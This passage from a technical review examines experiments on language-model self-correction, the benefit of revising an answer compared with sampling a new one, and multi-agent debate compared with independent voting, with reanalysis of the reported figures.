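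The follow-up also starts from the first paper's original claim that separating the contexts is enough to improve a review. Song has since narrowed that claim. In October 2026, Song still cited the first version of the follow-up and declined to rely on the conclusions of any of the earlier reports.

### The self-correction blind spot

One proposed explanation for why a model reviews a text differently in a new session is that models respond differently to the same words depending on who appears to have written them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured this by placing an identical error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. For example, when asked for 1 + 1, a model whose reply already contains "The answer is 3" may stop there. If the user's message contains the same wrong answer, the model points out that the sum is 2.

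The difference between these two conditions is the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot is 0% if the source of the error makes no difference and 100% if the model corrects only the user's errors. On school mathematics problems with an inserted mistake, the 14 openly available models reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the mistake was the user's and 18.3% when it was their own, a blind spot of 79%. The average blind spot over three sets of problems, from trivial questions to long solutions, was 64.5%.

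Because the error is the same in both conditions, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Tsui also found that shifting the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, towards the pattern for user text raised its accuracy after its own mathematical errors from 1.9% to 31.4%. The difference probably comes from training data, which contain many polished answers and very few in which the writer makes a mistake and corrects it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a similar effect in AI agents, which flagged a wrong claim much more often when it was labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a memory store instead of their own reasoning.

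Song argues that a fresh session should help because the artifact then arrives as outside input, which avoids the blind spot. This is plausible, but in Tsui's own-error condition the model continues from the mistake without being asked to check anything, while Song's same-session reviewer is explicitly asked to look for errors and answers in a new turn. Tsui found that even adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A full review request may therefore leave little for a fresh session to improve, which would fit the 1.5-point difference that remained in Song's experiment.

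The blind spot was small or even negative in models trained to reason at length before they answer, as most leading models now are. The 64.5% figure is for errors that the experimenter inserted. When Tsui showed three small models their own mistakes as if a user had made them, they corrected only 4.3 to 10.8%. The models had missed these errors in their own answers despite being able to correct them, so the effect also occurs with natural mistakes. They may not have had the knowledge to correct the rest, and a fresh session would not supply it.

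The blind spot confounds comparisons between self-refinement and reviewer panels. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly avoid it because each agent receives the others' text as outside input. A panel could then beat a self-critic even if its members had identical instructions and the same underlying model. A matched pass for such a panel must also present the draft as outside input in a new session. Otherwise, the effect of changing the apparent author will look like an effect of perspective.

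### From a list of errors to a better text

Both of Song's experiments end with a list of findings. No model revised the artifacts, so F1 measures how well the list matches the planted errors, not how good the revised text would be. In the first experiment, the average artifact-only review had 1.4 findings that matched a planted error and 3.1 that did not. Some of the 3.1 may be real defects that were already in the artifact. A writer who accepts every finding may still damage correct passages, but rejecting too many will leave real errors in place.

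*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) examined both the reviews and the revised answers that followed. Self-review caught a larger share of the wrong answers than any other kind of review, but it did not significantly raise accuracy. It also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct and needed 6.6 rejections per useful repair. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but needed only 2.3 rejections per useful repair, and it was the only reviewer to raise accuracy significantly.

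The false rejections did little harm because the answering model usually kept its answer. Self-review rejected 18 correct answers, and the model repeated 15 of them and changed three, all to wrong answers. If it had changed its answer after every false rejection, its accuracy would have been lower than with no review.

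## Answering questions: revising an answer compared with drawing a new one

When a question has one right answer, there is a simple alternative to revision, which is to ask the model the same question again. A revised answer is also a second attempt, and a second attempt can beat the first by luck. The effect of an extra pass on the score therefore splits in two:

revised answer − first answer = (new answer − first answer) + (revised answer − new answer)

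The first bracket is the effect of trying again, and the second is the effect of seeing the earlier answer. If the procedure always returns the latest attempt, the first bracket is zero on average, though it can look like a gain in a single run. If the procedure uses tests or a vote to choose among the attempts, trying again can help a lot. In both cases, the fair comparison is between a revised answer and a new one.

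### Early evidence against self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% after one round of review and 74.7% after two. GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%. Earlier papers had reported gains with similar prompts, but their procedures used the correct answer to decide when to stop. With that stopping rule, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3%, because it could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

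Huang and colleagues also re-examined a gain that Madaan and colleagues had reported on writing sentences with a long list of required words. The draft prompt didn't clearly require every word, but the critique prompt included an instruction to identify missing ones. With those prompts, self-refinement raised word coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the draft prompt clearly required all the words, the draft alone covered 81.8%, and self-refinement lowered this to 75.1%. The extra pass had helped by supplying an instruction that the original draft prompt lacked. A reviewer's perspective can produce a gain in the same way if it contains a criterion that the writer never received.

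### A second answer with and without the first

These experiments compared revised answers with first answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, added new answers as a control, and human participants. People and models each answered a question, then saw an earlier answer with a short explanation and decided whether to keep or change it. There were three tasks:

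- IMDb-Rating: guess the 1-to-10 rating that goes with a film review (908 reviews)
- MalAlgoQA: given a mathematics question and a selected answer, which may be wrong, choose which of four explanations leads to that answer (709 questions)
- TISER: answer open questions about the order of events (250 questions, with a language model judging the answers)

Ratings are scored by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the guess and the true rating, so lower is better. After seeing their own first answers, all five models did worse on ratings, with error rising by between 5.1% (Mistral-Large) and 29.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). On the other two tasks, the changes were small and went in both directions. The human participants, who were crowdworkers without special expertise, improved on all three tasks. Their error on ratings fell by 17.8%, and their accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% on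 MalAlgoQA and from 38.2% to 40.0% on TISER.

For the control, each model answered all the questions ten more times without seeing its first answers, and ten times with them. The table gives the averages as new answer / revised answer.

| Model | IMDb-Rating (error) | MalAlgoQA (% right) | TISER (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 1.75 / 1.88 | 73.8 / 74.2 | 47.1 / 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.97 / 2.24 | 76.7 / 76.2 | 49.4 / 49.0 |
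| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 / 2.05 | 82.9 / 80.9 | 53.0 / 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.74 / 2.01 | 79.4 / 79.2 | 52.6 / 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.81 / 1.96 | 95.7 / 95.4 | 54.0 / 53.6 |

The losses on ratings are much too large to be resampling noise. On MalAlgoQA, revised and new answers do not differ significantly for four models, and Claude loses 2.0 points. The one apparent gain on this task disappears when revised answers are compared with new ones. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 94.8% on its first answers to 95.3% on its revised ones, but its new answers averaged 95.7%, so its first run had scored slightly low by chance.

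On TISER, Claude's revised answers scored 1.8 points higher than new ones (p = 0.002), although Tao and colleagues write that revision never gave a significant improvement over a new answer. The difference remains significant after correction for all 15 comparisons, but it amounts to four or five questions out of 250. Part of it may come from luck in the original answers, which scored 53.6%, slightly above the 53.0% average for new ones.

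The rating task shows why an experiment on perspectives should include both the unrevised draft and a matched pass as baselines. If a matched pass without a perspective makes the draft worse, a reviewer with a perspective can beat it just by not making the draft worse. The perspective would then have a real effect, but the user would have done as well to keep the draft.

### An information measure that restates accuracy

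Tao and colleagues also express their results as information gain. Let p₁ be the share of ten runs that give the right answer before a revision, and p₂ the share after it. The gain in bits is

ΔI = log₂ p₂ − log₂ p₁

If a model is right in eight runs out of ten before revision and nine after, the information gain is 0.17 bits. For ratings, information gain is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the old error to the new one, so Claude's 29.2% increase in error is a loss of 0.18 bits. This puts both kinds of task on one scale but, as Tao and colleagues say, adds no evidence beyond accuracy and squared error. A negative information gain means only that the right answer became less likely or the error larger.

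The paper explains the results with an argument from information theory. A model computes its first answer from the question, so the answer can't contain any information about the correct answer that the question didn't, and rereading it shouldn't reduce uncertainty. This is true of an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion the question allows. Real models haven't, which is why writing out intermediate steps often helps them, even though those steps add no outside information. The argument would also rule out improvement by people who revise their own answers, so it can't explain why people improved and models didn't.

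The study didn't ask crowdworkers to answer again without seeing an earlier answer, so some of the human gains may come from reading the question twice. The second round also produced about twice as many human answers per question as the first, since people revised other participants' answers as well as their own. The human majority vote on MalAlgoQA rose from 90.3% to 97.6%. If that vote pooled all the second-round answers, some of the rise comes from having more votes.

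### Telling a model that its answer is wrong

Revision can fail because the model doesn't detect its errors or because it can't fix them. On MalAlgoQA, the models were 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so they had some ability to detect errors. On ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

A model that is clearly able to spot its errors may still not become more accurate by revising its answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, then changes 5% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. It loses four right answers and changes five wrong ones. If it picks each new answer at random from the other three options, it fixes only one or two of the five, and accuracy falls by about two points.

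To test correction separately, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each first answer was right or wrong, but not what the right answer was. This raised accuracy over ordinary self-revision for every model, by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and up to 7.4 for GPT-4o. Models kept 97% to 99.9% of the answers they were told were right. They corrected a much smaller share of the wrong ones: 41.3% for DeepSeek-R1, 37.2% for Claude, 33.4% for GPT-4o, 17.1% for Mistral-Large and 16.8% for Llama.

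Choosing at random among the three remaining options would correct 33.3% of the wrong answers. Llama started at 77.6% and reached 81.6% with the hint, but random guessing with the same hint would have reached about 85%. For the weaker models, then, much of the benefit of knowing which answers were wrong came from not changing the right ones. A reviewer could likewise raise accuracy without giving useful criticism, as long as it approves the right answers.

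### Up to five passes, alone or with a partner

An appendix to the same study comes closest to separating extra passes from different perspectives. Tao and colleagues ran up to five revision passes on MalAlgoQA in three ways:

- self-revision: a model repeatedly revises its own latest answer
- revision from two own samples: a model answers the question twice independently, then revises with both answers in view
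- revision with a second model: a model revises after seeing another model's first answer

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 took turns as the revising model and the partner. Gains from self-revision stopped immediately. The other two methods sometimes produced a larger change at the first step, with high variance, but almost no change afterwards. A gain appeared only at the first step and only when the partner was stronger than the revising model, and it disappeared when the two models swapped roles.

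Tao and colleagues add that the two models make different errors on about 30% of items, and conclude that this diversity doesn't lead to lasting improvement. But the 30% can't be a share of all questions in a single run. GPT-4o answered 19.9% of them wrong and DeepSeek-R1 5.2%, so the two models together missed at most 25.1%. The figure may count errors over several runs.

The same accuracies imply that DeepSeek-R1 was right and GPT-4o wrong on at least 14.7% of questions, while GPT-4o could have corrected DeepSeek-R1 on at most 5.2%. This left little room to detect any benefit from a weaker partner's different perspective. The stronger partner's help may come from its strength rather than its different perspective. The arms also differ in how many earlier answers the reviser sees. A cleaner test would use two models of similar accuracy and show the reviser the same number of answers in each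 arm.

Self-revision did no better with two newer models. Averaged over five runs, GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. The drop for GPT-5.2 is about three times its standard error, and the drop for GPT-5-mini is less than twice its standard error. Neither model's test included a control that drew a new answer instead of revising the first.

### What the second pass asked for

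Three features of the prompts limit how far these results apply. First, the prompt invites disagreement by telling the model to "either agree or disagree" with the earlier answer and not to copy its explanation. Some of the harm came from this wording, because when Tao and colleagues repeated the rating task with a prompt that allowed the model to change an answer only after finding a specific error, it changed far fewer answers and the loss shrank, but didn't disappear.

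The prompt also presents every earlier answer as another annotator's, even when the model wrote it. This makes the experiment closer to Song's fresh session than to self-revision in one conversation. It also means that the self-correction blind spot Tsui measured is unlikely to explain the lack of gains from revision.

The third feature is that the reply gives the new answer first, followed by a comment of one or two sentences. A model without a separate reasoning stage must therefore choose its answer before it writes any criticism. DeepSeek-R1 does reason first, but its accuracy on MalAlgoQA was about 95%, so it had little room to improve. For the other four models, the study tests the effect of seeing an earlier answer more than the effect of critique. The fixed sets of answers also leave less room for critique, since a model can only keep its choice or switch, whereas someone revising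 a report can fix one paragraph and keep the rest.

### Written critiques at equal cost

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Self-Refine with full written critiques. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, each answered 150 questions from two mathematics sets. Self-Refine used three passes, which took seven calls. The control drew independent answers until it had generated the same number of tokens, then returned the most common answer. Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points lower than the control in all six combinations of model and question set, and three of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

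In five of the six combinations, Self-Refine scored the same as a single answer without revision. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% on the easier set with and without revision. Self-Refine's three passes either changed no outcomes or fixed as many answers as they broke. The gap at equal compute therefore comes almost entirely from voting raising accuracy, rather than from critique lowering it.

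Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, broke the second attempt into smaller steps. Small models wrote short Python programs, and each failed program led to up to eight retries. One arm simply repeated the original request. A second also showed the failed program with a notice that it was wrong, and a third added the actual test results. After eight retries the 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved the following shares of 378 tasks:

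| Arm | Tasks solved | Change from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | |
| Repeat the request | 74.9% | +18.3 |
| Show the failed program | 68.8% | −6.1 |
| Add the test results | 68.8% | 0.0 |

Feedback appears to gain 12.2 points compared with no retry, but it loses 6.1 points compared with an equal number of new attempts. The likely cause is anchoring, in which a model stays close to the attempt it has just seen. Across the three Qwen models, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% when it couldn't. About half the attainable gain was achieved by the second retry.

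The penalty for showing the failed program shrinks as models get better, to a statistically insignificant 1.9 points at 7 billion parameters. Verma finds a correlation of 0.96 between a model's initial accuracy and the size of this penalty. This is partly because a better model fails fewer tasks, so the penalty has fewer tasks to affect. As a share of the tasks that needed a retry, the penalty is about 17% for both the weakest model and one with three times its initial accuracy. Verma's loop also stops as soon as a program passes the tests, which favours methods that produce varied attempts. A user without tests would have to find the good program among those attempts.

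Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent answers also beat chains of revisions for models trained to reason at length. They tested three explanations:

- Voting: applying the same vote to the revisions did not close the gap.
- Longer prompts: adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code left accuracy on programming problems almost unchanged, at 63.2% against 62.2%.
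- Less exploration: successive revisions resembled one another more than independent answers did, which they consider a main cause.

The models also reasoned for much less time when they could see earlier solutions. A comparison that matches only the number of answers therefore gives the independent answers more reasoning time. On a set of 30 competition problems, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems in its solution.

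Whether revision is worth the extra computation depends on how many answers it repairs and how many it breaks. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) alternated between revising answers and drawing new ones in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*. On competition mathematics, revision raised the accuracy of individual answers by 0.5 to 2.4 points. But 49% of first revisions reproduced the text exactly, and answers rarely changed after four revisions. Where revision broke more answers than it repaired, using all the computation for independent answers and a vote scored 8.7 points higher on average. With one model, revision led by 7.0 to 14.5 points because it fixed the format. Only 37% to 41% of that model's first answers ended in the box that the scoring program required, compared with at least 98% after revision.

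Two results favour revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive refinement beat voting by 6.6 to 8.9 points at equal token budgets, with one Qwen3 model on graduate-level science questions. The experiment forced both methods to use their full budgets, which may have prevented the drop in reasoning that Gu and colleagues observed. In *ReAPO* (2026), a paper on training models to use retries, a checker flagged failed attempts to the model. At large budgets, independent attempts needed about 1.7 times as many responses as retries to solve the same share of problems, but they did slightly better at very small budgets. These results show that new answers don't always beat revised ones, but the two still need to be compared.

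### Many rounds on open-ended tasks

Most of these tasks have one answer to check. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested four models over twelve turns on research ideas, programming and hard mathematics. From the second turn on, the model received only its previous output and an instruction such as "make it better", not the task.

In programming, the better models did best on their first turn. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 90% of the tests on that turn with one of the prompts, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under vague instructions, Sonnet 4's code grew more than fortyfold. Research ideas also drifted when models were told to make them more novel. Over three turns, one proposal to map ocean currents with small sensors rose from 6 to 9 out of 10 for originality and fell from 5 to 1 for feasibility. By the last turn, it described the ocean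 as the universe's unfinished autobiography. The model no longer had access to the original request, which may have contributed to these declines as much as repeated revision did.

Mathematics seems to be an exception. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% over the twelve turns, and to 82% when it was told to elaborate on each step. But with that same instruction, only 1% of the short phrases in its last reply were new. So large a rise is surprising when the text barely changed, even though changing a single number can make a solution correct. Another model graded the solutions and could see all twelve turns and the correct answer, so lenient grading is a plausible cause. The study also didn't test twelve independent attempts, so even if the rise is real, the results don't show that revision caused it.

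Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, measured how much critique changes open-ended output compared with run-to-run variation. Their system proposes biological explanations for unexpected findings, and a critic then challenges them. For each of four proprietary cases, they fixed the opening hypotheses and ran the rest of the system five times each with zero, one and five rounds of critique. A language model judged whether matched hypotheses from two runs described the same mechanism. The measure is

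extra divergence = share that differ between runs with different numbers of rounds − average share that differ between runs with the same number

The first round of critique added 34.5 percentage points of divergence, and the next four together added 1.3. Repeated runs without critique always gave the same mechanisms, while repeated runs with one round differed on 58% to 76% of them. Because the baseline changes in this way, the smaller gain after the first round may not reflect steeply diminishing returns.

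With the baseline included, a run with one round differs from a run without critique on about 68% of hypotheses, and from another run with one round on about 67%. Critique that changed each hypothesis at random would produce much the same pattern, including an extra divergence of about 34 points. Runs with one and five rounds also differ on about 68%. The 1.3 points therefore mean that any systematic effect of the last four rounds is small compared with the variation between runs, though those rounds may still have changed the hypotheses. Nobody yet knows which of the proposed mechanisms are correct, so the audit can't show whether the first round improved the hypotheses or only changed them.

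## Debate compared with solitary revision and with independent votes

In multi-agent debate, several agents, which may be copies of one model or different models, answer the same question. Each agent then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a vote usually decides the result. Each agent's reasoning can act as criticism of the others' answers, though no agent works only as a reviewer.

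Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers. If they outperform one agent that answers once, the cause could be the vote over their answers, the extra rounds of revision or the exchange of reasoning. Only the exchange brings in another reviewer's view, and two controls leave it out. In solitary revision, the same number of agents revise for the same number of rounds, but each sees only its own earlier answer. The other control is a vote over as many independent answers as the debate produces.

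In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared debate with a vote over independent answers. On school mathematics, a debate among three copies of ChatGPT did slightly better than a vote over three answers, but significantly worse than a vote over as many answers as the debate had used. They concluded that debate helps because it combines several answers, as a vote does, and not because the copies correct one another.

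### Ten copies with and without each other's reasoning

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with solitary revision in teams of ten copies of one small model. They used two difficult tests. GSM-Hard consists of school mathematics problems with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard of four-option questions from five subjects, including college physics and formal logic. All agents answered alone in the first round and revised in the next two, in one of three arms:

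- debate: the agent sees its own previous answer and the answers and reasoning of the nine others
- irrelevant text: the agent sees reasoning about unrelated problems in place of its peers' reasoning
- solitary revision: the agent sees only its own previous answer

In each arm, the team's result is its most common answer. The table gives the percentage of correct results after the third round, averaged over three runs. The Qwen row for GSM-Hard covers 1,017 problems, and every other row covers 100.

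| Test | Model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Irrelevant text | Solitary revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

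Debate doesn't have the highest score in any row. The result for Qwen on GSM-Hard is the most reliable, because it covers ten times as many problems and its runs differed by little more than a point. The irrelevant-text arm also makes it possible to split the effect of reading peers:

debate − solitary revision = (irrelevant text − solitary revision) + (debate − irrelevant text)

The split separates the effect of adding nine passages of any kind from the effect of making those passages about the problem. In percentage points:

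| Test | Model | Debate minus solitary revision | Adding any text | Making the text relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen | −2.2 | +2.2 | −4.4 |
| | Ministral | −27.6 | −17.0 | −10.6 |
| | Llama | −1.7 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | −6.0 | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| | Ministral | −3.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| | Llama | −2.7 | −4.0 | +1.3 |

Most of Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard comes from adding any text from other agents, even text about different problems. But Qwen gained from irrelevant text. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the unrelated solutions may have served as worked examples of arithmetic, which the original prompt lacked. Irrelevant text is therefore a strong control but not a neutral one. It is also shorter than the peers' reasoning. Qwen's input on GSM-Hard was 11,073 tokens per problem with irrelevant text and 15,812 in debate.

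Some of these differences are not robust. Qwen's three debate runs on MMLU-Hard scored 63%, 65% and 54%, and leaving the third run out of both arms reduces debate's deficit from 6 points to 2. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, debate scored 1.7 points higher than solitary revision on this test, but the difference was not significant. On GSM-Hard, debate still scored lowest at the higher temperature, but the three arms were within two points of one another.

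*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studies debates on 50 opinion questions with no right answers. In one test, models rated how far they still agreed with a position they had taken earlier, after reading either a peer's argument or irrelevant text of the same length. Agreement was lower after the argument. With Qwen3.8-27B, the most likely rating after a peer's objection fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, though the other model's rating rarely changed. The content of an argument can therefore matter apart from its length. But the models seldom changed their answers. Across whole debates, the last option an agent chose was the same as its first in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons.

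### Why the single-agent baseline is too low

Qwen's rise on GSM-Hard from 25.6% to around 60% mixes the effect of voting with that of revision. The 25.6% is the score of one agent answering once, while the figures around 60% are from votes by ten agents after three rounds.

For 39.7% of the problems, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer in the first round. Because a vote can't choose an answer that no agent gave, a first-round vote could have scored at most 39.7%. Solitary revision reached 61.0%, so at least 21.3 of its 35.4 points of improvement depend on the later rounds.

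Those rounds also used a different prompt. The first prompt limited agents to a concise answer of at most four lines, while the revision prompt had no such limit. In a separate test, one agent answered once with extra space and an instruction to check its calculations. It scored 43.5%, achieving about half of the improvement without a vote or a second round. Much of the apparent benefit of revision may therefore come from more room to calculate, much as Huang and colleagues traced an earlier gain to an instruction missing from the draft prompt. The comparison between debate and solitary revision doesn't have this problem, because both used the same first prompt.

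### Agreement and lost answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the losses partly by conformity. They define modal sycophancy as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for its peers' most common answer, and report a rate of 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. But in their appendix, they describe the measure as the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common one, which includes agents that had that answer from the start. In a test with a reasoning model, only 2.2% of agents changed their answers in the last round, yet modal sycophancy was 97.4%. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 87.2% of each Qwen team already agreed before any agent had read another's answer, so a rate of 85.5% afterwards is weak evidence of conformity.

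Comparing agreement after debate with agreement after solitary revision gives better evidence of the effect of reading peers' responses. On GSM-Hard, 83.5% of the agents in a Qwen team gave the same answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after revising alone. For Llama, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. Across the two models and tests, reading peers' responses increased agreement by 8 to 21 percentage points but did not make the teams more accurate.

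The paper's other main measure is the oracle gap. Oracle accuracy is the share of problems on which at least one agent has the right answer, and the gap is oracle accuracy minus the team's score. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one agent was right on 53.0% of problems but the team scored 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna interpret the gap as correct answers that teams discard because of peer influence.

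However, on MMLU-Hard the gap was larger without peers than with them: 21.0 points versus 13.7 for Qwen, 22.7 versus 19.0 for Ministral, and 41.7 versus 24.3 for Llama. Agents that revise alone give more varied answers, so at least one is more likely to be right by luck. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. A large gap on a multiple-choice test can therefore reflect the variety of the answers as much as a failure to choose the right one.

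Ministral's results on GSM-Hard are more convincing, because lucky guesses are rare when the answer is a large number. The gap there was 32.3 points with peers and 18.7 without. In the last round of debate, agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time, while those with a wrong answer corrected it 10.7% of the time. Solitary revision solved 100 cases that debate did not. In 96 of them, at least one debater had been right in the first round, and on average 4.8 of the ten had been.

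### The cost of reading peers

By the paper's totals, debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision, although the abstract puts the lower end at 2.1. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, debate used 18,240 tokens per problem and solitary revision used 5,396. Nearly all the extra tokens were input, because each debater read the responses of nine others in every round.

In all six rows of the token table, irrelevant text and solitary revision have exactly the same number of output tokens, such as 2,336 for Qwen on GSM-Hard and 4,249 for Ministral on MMLU-Hard. Two arms with different prompts and different scores would be very unlikely to match six times. One set of figures may be a copy of the other, so the output token counts for both arms are uncertain. The conclusion that debate uses more tokens probably still holds, because it depends mainly on input tokens.

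Token limits can also distort the scores. With a limit of 350 tokens per answer on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's last-round debate outputs were cut off before they stated an answer, and debate trailed solitary revision by 26.3 points. With the 1,024-token limit used in the main results, it trailed by 3.3 points. GSM-Hard kept the shorter limit, but at most 0.9% of outputs there were unreadable. In both tests, debaters saw no more than about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, so the experiment tests the exchange of short excerpts rather than full arguments.

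Three smaller follow-ups gave mixed results. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, debate again scored lower than solitary revision on GSM-Hard (58.6% compared with 63.0%). A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% in debate and 50.0% when they revised alone, but on MMLU-Hard the same team scored 48.0% in debate and 54.5% alone. With the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, debate scored highest on MMLU-Hard, at 90.0%, compared with 87.0% for solitary revision and 86.0% for a first-round vote. The last two tests used 100 questions each, and the mixed-team results come from single runs.

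### Three debaters against nine independent votes

The main table in *The Cost of Consensus* does not include a vote over independent answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) used such votes as their main control in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They tested 23 openly available models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 problems per task. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table below gives the average accuracy in percent.

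| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine votes | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

Debate gains 3.3 points over a single agent on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Nine independent votes gain 3.1, 6.9 and 8.0 points over the same baseline. The effect of the exchange between agents is the difference between these gains, which is +0.2, −0.3 and −2.3 points. Only the loss on CommonsenseQA is statistically significant. Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but debaters also had to read one another's answers, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

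The single-agent scores may be too low here as well. According to the appendix, the lone agent is prompted to double-check its answer, so its scores may measure self-revision rather than a first answer. The small model Llama-3.2-3B scored 17% on MMLU as a lone agent, which is worse than guessing among four options, but 49% in debate and 45% with nine votes. A weak baseline would exaggerate the gains from both debate and voting but wouldn't affect the comparison between them.

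Debaters corrected one another on balance, changing a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. But a vote over nine answers also corrects many of the errors of a vote over three, without any exchange between agents, so improvement over the first round isn't enough to show that debate helped.

Most of the benefit of debate comes from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, average accuracy was 84.6% after the first round, 87.2% after the second, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after each of the next three. Each round also adds three answers, so these figures alone can't show that the first exchange is better than three more independent attempts. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), a study of how debating agents reach decisions, accuracy on the StrategyQA question set rose with more agents and fell with more rounds.

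Mixing models didn't give debate an advantage either. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with nine independent votes from the same models. Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%, and the difference was nearly the same on a second set of problems. Some teams of weaker models beat their best member by ten points or more, but this happened more often with voting than with debate. Debate did win in one arm, where teams of four different models, with the weakest used twice, scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU by debating than by voting.

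The study also found two technical faults that could have reversed its conclusions. Long debates exceeded the amount of text some models could take in, so the agents returned nothing and the scoring program counted their answers as wrong. Fixing this reduced debate's deficit against voting from 1.84 points to 0.06. The second fault favoured debate on a set of very hard science questions. A limit on reasoning length cut off independent attempts before they reached an answer, while debaters could finish early by building on their peers' answers. Removing the limit turned debate's 3.2-point lead into a 0.6-point deficit. A comparison with equal numbers of answers is still unfair if one method is more likely to run out of space.

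### Personas for debaters

All the agents in these debates had the same instructions. Ferreira and colleagues also gave each debater a persona, such as a chess grandmaster, a Baroque music theorist or a Zen master who speaks only in riddles. This resembles giving each reviewer on a panel different instructions, although none of the personas has a particular kind of error to look for.

To measure how different three personas are, they turned each description into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. If the three similarities are a, b and c, the diversity of the team is

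D = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

D is 0 if all three personas are identical and 1 if they are entirely unrelated. For each model, they ranked all 19,600 possible trios by this measure and tested 11 of them, from the most similar to the most different. This makes it possible to separate the effect of having personas at all from the effect of making them different. In percentage points, relative to a debate without personas:

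| Task | Three similar personas | Change from similar to different | Three different personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | +1.6 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | +2.9 | −4.4 |

Debates among three different personas did better than debates among three similar ones, but worse than debates without personas. As with the film ratings, the result would be misleading without the untreated baseline. Ferreira and colleagues call the loss from using personas a "persona tax" and suggest that playing a role uses capacity that a small model needs for the task. The loss was smaller in more capable models. With the largest model, the most diverse persona team beat nine independent votes on MMLU, by 87% to 83%.

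The improvement from similar to different personas may come from the particular characters in each team rather than from their diversity. The effect of individual personas varied by 21 points, and the most similar trios consisted of characters who judge everything by a single measure, which may make them bad at answering questions. Comparing mixed teams with teams of three grandmasters, three music theorists and so on would show whether a mixture does better than the average of its members.

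More diverse personas also didn't lead to more disagreement in the first round, so they didn't give the team a wider range of answers to debate. The persona teams used a slightly different temperature from the teams without personas, but temperature changed accuracy by no more than about 0.4 points in a separate test with votes.

### Equal limits and unequal use

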